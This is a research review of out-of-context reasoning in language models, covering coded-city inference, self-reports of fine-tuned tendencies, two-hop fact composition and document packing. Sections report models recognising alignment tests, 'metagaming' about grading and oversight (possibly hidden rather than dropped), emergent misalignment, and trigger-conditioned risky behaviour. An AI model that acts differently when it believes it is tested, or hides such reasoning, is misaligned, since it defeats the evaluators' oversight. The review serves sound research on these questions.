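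A network can learn that "City 50337" is Paris from distances seen in separate gradient steps, probably because it can already predict roughly how far Paris is from other places. A change that makes it treat "City 50337" like "Paris" improves its predictions on thousands of examples, whereas memorising one distance improves only one. Each example pushes the weights slightly towards treating the two names alike, whenever it appears in training.

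Another result suggests that the model infers the city during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning, it did no better than the baseline at identifying the city. If that model can't work out the answer from examples in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to be working it out from recalled examples when asked.

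The other four tasks used coins, functions and logical variables:

| Task | What one training example contains | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction between a coded city and a known one | Which city the code stands for | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Weak on exact values, but the probabilities that 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models gave reflected whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
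| Functions | An input and output of a function with a random name | The function's formula | About 65% for x − 1, no sign of success for x + 5 |
| Mixture of functions | Three input–output pairs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several named variables is odd or even | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

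The Coins task is the best demonstration that a model can combine evidence from many documents. Each document contained one flip, and even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence. But models trained on either bias preferred the answer 0.8, and the researchers could tell the two groups apart only because those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. GPT-4 was good at distinguishing biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-3.5 failed at this too.

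Some failures came from the model's priors. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. When the function was x + 5, it often answered x + 2 or x + 3, which is the right kind of function but the wrong constant. The researchers concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

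These results concern facts about the world. They carry over to self-inference most easily when the training text uses a name for the model, as the name "City 50337" let the network link the clues about that city. A tendency has no such name, and someone who trains a model on a thousand cautious answers doesn't label them as evidence about caution. Of the five tasks, the mixture of unnamed functions is closest to this case, and the models did poorly on it.

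### Describing a tendency nobody named

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) tested the harder case by fine-tuning models on examples of behaviour that shared an unstated tendency, then asking the models to describe that tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) reran three of those settings on openly available models from Google and Alibaba.

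In one setting, the model repeatedly chooses between options such as a large reward with a 50% chance and a smaller guaranteed one, and the training answer is always the risky option. In another, it writes code with security flaws. In the third, it plays Make Me Say, a game in which it must get an unsuspecting person to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself. In all three settings, the training examples show only the behaviour.

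Afterwards the researchers asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the game, they asked which of ten listed words the model wanted the user to say. With ordinary fine-tuning across all layers, answers correctly described the learned behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for the game's two target words.

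A model might say "risk" because the question is leading, or because training on any lottery makes lotteries salient. One control is to train a second model on the safe options and ask it the same questions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained some models on risky options and others on safe ones, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the model's own training. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the changes learned from risky choices and asked the insecure-code questions, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers described the tendency the questions were about. So fine-tuning didn't make the models claim whatever tendency they were asked about.

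A model's self-reports can also change when further training changes its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average after training on the wrong answers and 0.14 after training on the correct ones. Across all fifteen models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

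The two measures didn't fall equally, though. After the correct answers, the trivia models' measured harmfulness was still 0.43. The gap came from the smaller models, which had gone back to describing themselves as harmless while still giving harmful replies. Developers relying on self-ratings alone would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

### Evidence that the reports are not about the self

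The most direct attempt to give a model a new identity through scattered facts uses a dataset, also from Betley and colleagues, of harmless biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler, none of which identifies him alone. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset and asked it "Who are you?" The model often gave answers like "the chancellor of Germany", but it was equally likely to answer Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?"

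The model evidently combined the scattered clues, because it produced a name that they implied but never stated. However, it did not link the name specifically to itself. An experimenter who asked only about the model's identity would have mistakenly concluded that it had inferred a fact about itself.

The insecure-code model had similar trouble. When asked "Who are you? Describe yourself" 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 identified itself the same way every time. When asked whether it differed from a standard assistant, it usually gave a vague answer about being unfiltered, and once described itself as a specialist in romance writing. This confusion can't be seen in answers to the one-word and numerical questions common in this research. Graham and colleagues also note that this model lost 16 points on a mathematics test, so some of the incoherence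 may come from general damage caused by the fine-tuning.

Blandfort and Pawar reach a similar conclusion about models without such fine-tuning. When they showed models the exact test questions, a given model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (+0.35) than with its own predictions (+0.24). Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before fine-tuning.

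These findings are compatible with the successes, because fine-tuning on one extreme tendency gives a model a large and unusual trait to report, while the differences between ordinary assistants are subtle. The evidence supports the claim that scattered examples can make what a model says about itself more accurate, but there is much less evidence that the model has worked out something about itself as distinct from other speakers.

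### A constant direction in the activations

Wang and colleagues offer a simple account of how a model could describe a tendency that it has only ever acted out. They studied fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights W fixed and trains a small addition to them. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where A and B are the trained matrices, r is their rank, which limits how complex the addition can be, and α is a scaling constant. In principle the added term BAx can point in a different direction for every input.

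The researchers fine-tuned a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 adapter, then recorded the vector it added to the layer's activations at 20 token positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all of the 40 vectors lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the layer to add one fixed vector, whatever the text was about.

The researchers then discarded the LoRA matrices and added such a vector to the original model, a technique known as steering. On the risk task, this worked as well as fine-tuning. The words that the vector for a safety-preferring model most favoured included "cautious" and "lowering", along with Chinese and Russian words for reduction. The researchers hypothesise that the model already has a general representation of risk or caution, that many parts of the network use it, and that fine-tuning amplifies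 it. The same shift would then change both which lottery the model picks and which word it uses to describe itself.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to the other two settings. A single trained vector produced correct self-descriptions in 87% of answers about insecure code, and in 66% and 61% for the game's two words, slightly better overall than the fine-tuning it replaced. They also found that rank-1 LoRA on one layer is enough to induce the self-reports. The single direction in that case is a consequence of the method, because a rank-1 addition is always a multiple of one vector. The rank-64 additions are stronger evidence, because they could have been more complicated but also converged on one direction. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, which is evidence against a general faculty of self-knowledge that both activated.

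The account has limits. For the coded cities and functions, the researchers had to add their vector only at the tokens of the code name, because adding it everywhere would have made the model treat every city as Tokyo. LoRA across all layers, the more usual approach, produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on those two tasks, so the account may not describe how GPT-3.5 solved them. The account also failed to explain self-reports of conditional behaviour. Models trained to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present learned to do so almost perfectly, but neither LoRA nor a steering vector enabled them to report having a trigger.

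Researchers also cannot reliably predict which direction fine-tuning will move a model. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in similar ways and without a clear lean. The models may simply have learned to express opinions.

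### Whether this is inference, and why order may matter little

A model that calls itself a risk-taker after training on unlabelled choices meets the definition of out-of-context reasoning, because the conclusion was in neither its prompt nor its training text. Reaching that conclusion also required finding what the choices had in common, a form of induction that happened during training.

There seems to be no step in which the model considers its own behaviour. If fine-tuning makes "risk" more likely everywhere, the model picks risky lotteries and outputs "risk" for the same reason, much as a person in a bad mood might both snap at a friend and write a gloomy diary entry. The diary entry would be evidence of the mood even if the person hadn't reflected on it. Asking the model about others would test this explanation, because a model that has only been shifted towards risk should also describe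 the user, or AI systems in general, as more inclined to take risks. The model that answered "Hitler" to "Who am I?" shows that this sort of spillover can happen.

There is some evidence that a model can sometimes detect a shift in its activations as well as be affected by it. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Jack Lindsey inserted vectors for particular concepts into a model's activations, and the model reported them about 20% of the time, with no false reports when nothing had been inserted. It is unknown whether models also detect such shifts in the fine-tuning experiments.

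If training only has to find a fixed shift, the order of the examples should matter little. Let v be the size of the shift towards risk, and suppose that each risky example has the loss ½(v − 1)². Any two such examples have the same gradient and the same second derivative, so the Lie bracket H_B g_A − H_A g_B is exactly zero, and swapping them changes nothing. Real examples differ, but their order doesn't matter to the extent that they all push the model in the same direction for the same reason.

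This changes when the examples disagree. If safe examples have the loss ½(v + 1)², which pulls v towards −1, and the learning rate is 0.1, then alternating risky and safe examples brings v to within about 0.05 of zero. A hundred risky examples followed by a hundred safe ones leave v at almost exactly −1, and the opposite order leaves it at almost exactly 1, so the model's self-description would depend entirely on which block came last. The experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues fits this pattern, as the models' self-ratings moved towards whatever they had trained on most recently. It doesn't test order, though, because no model trained on the correct answers first and the wrong ones second.

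On the sequence view, when a model has to link facts from two documents, the order of the documents can matter even if they don't conflict. The constant-direction account gives no reason to expect shuffling to be harmless in such cases.

### Situational awareness in 2026

Berglund and colleagues thought GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness. Current models have much more. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) analyzed the reasoning model o3 at successive points in reinforcement learning. Over a stretch of capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share of capability tests in which it wrote this stayed at zero, so it had not simply started calling everything an alignment test.

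The analysis also tracks metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, whether or not the reasoning is correct. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, and newer models have shown the same increase during training. It is uncommon in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, and none of those cases showed the model recognising that it was in deployment.

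The knowledge is often patchy. The evaluation organisation METR noticed that GPT-5 would correctly infer that it was being tested but name the wrong organisation as the tester, often Redwood Research. How often o3 mentioned being tested also depended on the consequences of its score. In one scenario, these mentions rose during training when the prompt warned that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when it warned that a low score would. A low rate of mentions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. In another scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or had stopped writing it down.

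Models know less about their own dispositions than about when they are being tested. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

The o3 result is at most suggestive about data ordering. The model wrote out its reasoning, so this isn't strictly out-of-context reasoning, although the facts it used about how developers test models must largely have come from training. The rise during reinforcement learning might mean that the model learned new facts about its situation at that stage, or that it learned to use facts from pretraining because doing so was rewarded. Measurements along a single run can't distinguish these explanations or show what would have happened if the stages had come in another order.

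### What success under shuffling leaves open

The experiments on clues and tendencies show that a model can draw some conclusions from scattered text without a carefully designed order. But none of them compared different orders of the same data, so they don't rule out an effect of order.

*Connecting the Dots* comes closest to testing the effect of data order. Each of its ten GPT-3.5 runs on the cities task used a different data order, but also different code names and phrasings, so any variation between runs combines the effects of all three. Even if only the order differed, a comparison with ten runs on each side could miss sizable effects. By the standard sample-size formula for comparing two averages, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference were at least 1.25 times the standard deviation between shuffles. Average success was 56%, which leaves plenty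 of room for a better order to help.

Similar results across different shuffles would also be weak evidence of what happens when the data is arranged in blocks, for example with all the distances to Asian cities first and all the distances to American cities last.

The fine-tuning data was shuffled only within its own stage. Every model in these experiments had finished pretraining before it was trained on the first clue, so it had already learned where Paris was, how to write German and what risk meant. The explanations for the models' success depend on the clues connecting to that earlier knowledge. None of these experiments trained a model on the distances to City 50337 before it had learned any geography. Such a model might memorise the distances as isolated numbers, and might or might not connect them to Paris later.

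## Whether two facts must share a document

In the coded-city experiments, thousands of clues all pushed the network towards the same answer. Two facts that share only a middle term give it far less help in linking them. A network can perfectly learn both that Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin and which language Pangolin speaks without ever linking the two, because knowing which language Latent AI's chatbot speaks doesn't make the first fact any easier to predict. Several groups have tested whether models link such facts anyway, and whether putting both in one document helps. Their experiments all used ordinary facts about people, places and dates, so they don't measure what a model infers about itself.

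### Facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Each triplet yields two simple questions (whom Russ married and where Hay was born) and one two-hop question (where Russ's spouse was born). The researchers wrote two kinds of answer to the two-hop question, one that spelled out the steps and one that gave only the city. They used templates to word each question and answer in 30 ways.

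For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two-hop questions with both kinds of answer, so the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243, it included only the two single facts, in separate documents. The training data totaled 68,580 question-answer pairs, and the models trained on each once. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the 243 triplets.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered the two-hop questions well when they could write down Hay's name first, but all four performed at chance when they had to give the city immediately.

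Accuracy alone could miss partial learning, because a model might consider the right city more likely than most without ranking it first. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training, so the models considered the right city about as likely as the birthplace of somebody else's spouse.

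The models may have failed because they stored the facts in the wrong layers. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so a model that stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10 retrieves Hay too late to look up where Hay was born. But if the facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and the models should have answered about half the questions correctly.

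Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway. They trained Llama on the marriages, updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces, updating only layers 12 to 24, and then on the two-hop questions, updating every layer. They ran this cycle twice. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The schedule also put both sets of facts before the questions that follow from them, which is the order to use if the sequence view is right. But it's a poor test of that view, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts.

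Another attempt added a loss term that trained the network to represent "Hay" where a question mentions Russ's spouse. The network learned to do this for the training questions, but this didn't generalize to new ones.

### Facts in the same document

The researchers then put the two facts about each triplet into one document, with the marriage first, and left the rest of the experiment unchanged. Llama now answered two-hop questions better than chance without writing out any steps. It also beat chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other triplets.

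Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the success with shared documents may not be reasoning. If "Russ" comes before "Showing" in the same document, training can teach the network directly that Showing tends to follow Russ. The model could then answer correctly without using Hay. This shortcut doesn't exist with separate documents, because Russ predicts only Hay. The shortcut also requires the city to come after the person in the document, because of the reversal curse.

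The same problem affects tests on real facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may get this right because her name and "United States" appeared in the same training sequences. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last terms might have appeared together in training.

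A follow-up experiment by Balesni and colleagues gives some support to the shortcut explanation. Inserting details about Russ and Hay between the two facts, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and inserting facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance.

A network that had learned only which cities shared a document with Russ would produce a similar pattern. In the original documents it would have one candidate city. Three extra couples would give it four candidates, so its best guess would be right about 25% of the time, and ten would give it eleven, for about 9%. Its loss would still beat chance, because it would have narrowed hundreds of cities down to eleven. However, a network that combined the facts might also struggle to learn from such crowded documents.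 The wrong answers could help to separate the two explanations. If the model names the right city no more often than each of the other cities in the document, it has probably learned only which cities appear with Russ.

The difference would matter for self-inference. Suppose one article reports that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that the company's chatbot answers in German. A model trained on that article could learn to associate Pangolin with German, which would be enough to get the language right. But that association wouldn't help the model connect Pangolin to anything else it has read about Latent AI, such as how the company tests its products.

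### One entity in two roles

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the obstacle comes from how the network represents the bridge entity. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the network to turn "Russ" into activations that will output the word "Hay", while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to start from "Hay" as an input word. A two-hop question requires the result of the first lookup to serve as the starting point of the second, but nothing in the training has made the two forms match. Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay", which then becomes ordinary input.

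The hypothesis also has to account for another experiment, in which Llama partly succeeded. The researchers taught it only one new fact per question and relied on pretraining for the other. For instance, they told it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts each, Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts, knew about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without chain of thought. Combining the facts perfectly would have given about 65%, so Llama answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts, even though the training data contained no two-hop questions.

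The researchers were surprised, because the model had learned the fact about Scala by fine-tuning, just as it had learned the fact about Russ. Preliminary checks ruled out the learning rate, the number of epochs and the rewording as explanations. The bridge entities differ, however. Before fine-tuning, Llama had been trained on many sentences about Scala, some leading up to the name and others starting from it, which would have favored a single representation that worked in both roles. Hay, by contrast, appeared in only two facts.

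Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the hypothesis by intervening inside the network. Shi fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changes to facts they already knew, for example that a woman was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked who was head of state of her country. The models repeated the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of these two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts. Between a quarter and just over half of the wrong answers were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" instead of a head of state, as expected if the network had stored Japan mainly as a word to output.

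To repair the bridge, Shi ran the original model on "This is about Japan", copied its activations at the word "Japan", and pasted them into the fine-tuned model at the point where the question refers to her country. On one form of the questions, this alone raised the Qwen 2.5 models' accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Pasting in the old country, or an unrelated one, gave at most 20%. So the models could still get from Japan to its head of state, but fine-tuning had left the bridge in a form that this step couldn't use. Shi also added a term to the training loss that pulled the bridge towards the usable form. Accuracy then rose to 62–71%, without two-hop examples or a document containing both facts.

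Other work traces the difficulty to the later of the two facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts and two-hop questions built from some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the later fact had served as the later step in some training question, whether or not the earlier fact had been part of one. If the later fact had only appeared on its own, the models never learned to use it, however long they trained.

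Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on which layers look up each fact. When a network learns a fact on its own, the lower layers can look it up and the upper layers only have to pass the answer on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers must do the other lookup, which they were never trained to do. This would explain both results with Llama, because Hay's birthplace had only ever appeared alone, whereas pretraining text probably used Scala's creator in many longer chains.

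If this is right, running the same layers twice should help, because the lower layers can then look up facts for both steps. This design, called a looped transformer, succeeded on every type of two-hop question in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that on their data an ordinary looped model answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity was missing from all the two-hop training examples. Two versions that fed the bridge entity into the second pass as if it were an input word answered nearly all of them, but only when trained on the answers alone. When the models trained on every token, as language models do, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the models could still recall both facts.

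### An experiment where adjacency did not help

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, directly tested putting related facts in the same text and found almost no benefit. They invented people with names like ReverentDawn, gave them birth years from 1991 to 2010, and wrote statements about them, such as that two were born in the same year. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B until it got over 90% of these facts right. They put the related facts in separate texts in one condition and joined them within one context window in the other, much as document packing joins separate documents.

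On questions asking for a birth year, the model scored at most 5% with separate facts and 6% with adjacent ones; guessing would score 5%. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 50.5% to 52.3% with separate facts and 51.5% to 52.6% with adjacent ones. With the facts in the prompt, it scored at least 84.7% on every task.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why only one found an effect. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of worked two-hop examples, while the basic comparison by Hu and colleagues used none. This difference is probably not the main reason, since adding examples of the reasoning in a further experiment brought no significant improvement.

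The direction of the facts may matter more. In one of the tasks, the training text states that X was born in 2000 and that X was born in the same year as Y, and the question asks when Y was born. The model has to start from Y and work back to X, which the reversal curse may prevent. If "2000" also comes before "Y" in the joined text, the model can't learn to predict the year from Y by association either. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by always putting the facts in logical order. However, direction can't be the whole explanation, because placing the facts next to each other did no better in a harder version where the chain ran forwards and the model also had to adjust the year by one.

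Hu and colleagues also trained their model to state the relevant facts before answering. This helped it compare two people's birth years, but the model still performed at chance when it had to recall who was born in the same year as whom. By contrast, the models that learned about Russ and Hay could chain their facts as soon as they were allowed to write them down. A model can't combine relations that it can't retrieve even when asked to, so the null result is fairly weak evidence against the benefit of a shared document.

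| Experiment | What the model learned by fine-tuning | Two-hop examples in training | Result without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, separate documents | Both facts | Yes | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, shared document | Both facts | Yes | Above chance, perhaps by association |
| Balesni and colleagues, one familiar fact | The earlier fact | No | About 20% |
| Hu and colleagues, separate texts | Both facts | No | Chance |
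| Hu and colleagues, adjacent texts | Both facts | No | At or barely above chance |
| Shi, ordinary fine-tuning | The earlier fact, replacing an old one | No | About 30% |

These results count against the strict version of the togetherness view. Sharing a document isn't necessary, since the model could combine Scala with its creator although no document named both the fictional programmer and the creator, and it isn't always enough either. Familiarity with the bridge entity seems to matter a lot, but no experiment in the table shows what familiarity consists of. Facts from pretraining come earlier than fine-tuned ones, appear in more documents, and play more roles in those documents. An experimenter could separate these differences by introducing an invented company during fine-tuning through thousands of varied documents, some of them using facts about it as the later step of a chain, and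 then teaching the model one new fact that leads to the company.

### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these experiments used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which may be too small to show much two-hop reasoning without written steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability barely emerges at 8 billion parameters, even after pretraining on a trillion tokens. Only the 8-billion-parameter models reached about 50% accuracy on a simple question about birth years that required finding an intermediate person. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

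Larger models do considerably better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on chains of real facts that few people would have written down together. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops.

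Those scores for Gemini and Claude were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added to the prompt after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini's two-hop score was 46% and Claude's was 17%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt prompted it to answer immediately and rejected any reply that came with reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores.

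OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in an informal test from 2026. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor honoured by Belgrade's airport, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%.

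Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani suspects this is because Astra is a looped transformer, and each loop gives the network another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. That would fit results from small looped models, though OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent in general.

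These scores show that frontier models can combine facts that probably never shared a document. But neither test taught the models anything new, and every fact tested could have appeared many times in pretraining. A frontier model might still fail to combine two facts that each appeared in a handful of recent documents, as GPT-4o did with Russ and Hay.

### A new fact about a familiar name

Now suppose Pangolin is a well-known chatbot whose name the model learned in pretraining, and the model later trains on a few documents containing a new fact about Pangolin. Whether the model can use that fact without writing out its reasoning should depend on where the fact falls in the chain.

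The most favourable case is one where the new fact links Pangolin to something the model already knows. If a late document mentions that METR is testing Pangolin, and a prompt then addresses the model as Pangolin, the model has to connect its name to METR, and METR to what it already knows about METR's testing methods. The Scala questions have the same structure. Llama answered about 20% of them, and a frontier model would probably do better. A model could therefore learn a good deal about its situation from one sentence, even if no document mentioned both Pangolin and METR's methods. If the tester were a new organisation described only in other late documents, the model would have to combine two new facts, and the experiments with separate documents suggest that it would fail.

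The inference is harder when the prompt doesn't supply the name. The model must then connect the assistant in this conversation to Pangolin, and Pangolin to the new fact. The familiar link comes first and the new fact second, the reverse of the Scala experiment. The small transformers of Zhang and colleagues failed with this arrangement because they had been trained on the later fact only in isolation. So a model might reliably identify itself as Pangolin and report the new fact when asked about Pangolin, yet not act on that fact in an ordinary conversation. A system prompt that begins with the model's name would remove the extra step.

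Chain of thought would also make it unimportant whether two facts shared a training document, because a model that writes "I am Pangolin, and METR is testing Pangolin" then has both facts in its context. The arrangement of the training text should therefore matter most for conclusions that a model reaches without writing anything down.

A late document may also contradict what the model learned about itself in pretraining. Suppose another well-known company buys Pangolin from Latent AI, and a few fine-tuning documents report the sale. If the model behaves like those that Shi edited, it will name the new owner when asked who owns it. But when asked about its owner's policies, it may still describe Latent AI's, or just give the new owner's name.

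## Packing documents into one training sequence

Balesni and colleagues brought two facts together by writing them into one document. Packing separate documents into one training sequence might do the same without changing the text, but whether this helps depends on whether the model can attend across documents. All the experiments on packing use ordinary text and questions, so they measure how well models recall and combine facts in general, not what a model infers about itself.

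### What packing changes in the loss

Suppose a sequence holds document A, with tokens a₁ to aₚ, followed by document B, with tokens b₁ to b_q. With cross-document attention, the network predicts every token from everything before it in the sequence, so the total loss is

L_on = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(bⱼ | A, b₁ … bⱼ₋₁)

If the developer blocks cross-document attention, A drops out of the second term:

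L_off = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(bⱼ | b₁ … bⱼ₋₁) = L(A) + L(B)

The loss on the packed pair is the sum of the losses the two documents would have in separate sequences. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so training on the packed pair changes the weights exactly as it would if the two documents were in different sequences of the same batch.

The equality also requires B's position in the sequence to make no difference. The network receives information about each token's position, and B's first token might be at position 1 or position 401. Developers can restart the position count at each document, as Reflection did for Beam. The models in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) don't need this because they use rotary positions, which affect attention only through the distance between two tokens. That distance is the same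 wherever the document starts.

With cross-document attention, the loss on B falls whenever A makes B easier to predict. If the two documents are unrelated, an ideal predictor would gain nothing from A. In the Pangolin example, A is "Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin" and B is "Latent AI's chatbot answers in German". A makes the name "Latent AI" easier to predict in B, but not the word "German", so at first connecting Pangolin with German doesn't lower the loss. However, the network has its activations for "Pangolin" available while it learns to predict "German", and the gradient can strengthen a connection from one to the other. This could produce the same direct association that may explain Balesni and colleagues' success with shared documents. Because of the reversal curse, it would help only if the document naming Pangolin came first.

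Attention can also reduce what the network stores in its weights. When the network gives the correct token probability p, the gradient pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose two packed documents both say that Latent AI makes Pangolin, and the network would give "Pangolin" a probability of 0.1 from its weights alone. If copying the name from the first document raises the probability to 0.9, the push from the second document falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The network then learns to copy and learns less about Latent AI. Packing related documents could therefore help a model link facts while weakening its memory of them.

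### An experiment with packed Wikipedia articles

*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, published by Gabriele Prato and colleagues in December 2025, is the most direct test of packing. They continued pretraining three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) on Wikipedia articles until the training loss stopped falling. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about the articles and tested them on further questions without showing them any articles.

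The researchers took articles and questions from two public collections, using the easy part of HotpotQA and a random tenth of 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has about 1.6 million documents in all. Each question comes with a list of articles, some that contain the answer and some that are decoys on similar subjects. To build a training sequence, the researchers drew articles at random from one question's list and put a separator between them. They built new sequences at the start of every epoch and left cross-document attention on.

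Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the hallucination rate in brackets. The hallucination rate is the percentage of articles whose title the model recalled correctly but whose text it got wrong.

| Articles per sequence | Gemma 2 2B, HotpotQA | Gemma 2 2B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no packing) | 58.6 (15.5) | 69.8 (9.2) | 56.7 (31.2) | 62.3 (21.8) |
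| 2 | 63.7 (11.1) | 75.1 (2.0) | 64.9 (14.2) | 76.4 (5.2) |
| 4 | 64.6 (13.4) | 76.7 (1.3) | 66.9 (21.4) | 78.5 (4.6) |
| 6 | 62.9 (20.7) | 76.9 (1.8) | 67.5 (24.9) | 79.2 (4.6) |
| 8 | 62.1 (27.7) | 75.6 (2.8) | 66.2 (28.4) | 77.5 (7.7) |
| 10 | 57.7 (47.4) | 76.2 (4.9) | 62.6 (44.5) | 77.3 (8.5) |

Packing a few articles together helped both models on both collections. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tested only without packing and with pairs, improved from 64.3% to 72.3% on HotpotQA and from 66.5% to 77.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Varying the number of articles per sequence, for example between two, four and eight, worked about as well as keeping it fixed.

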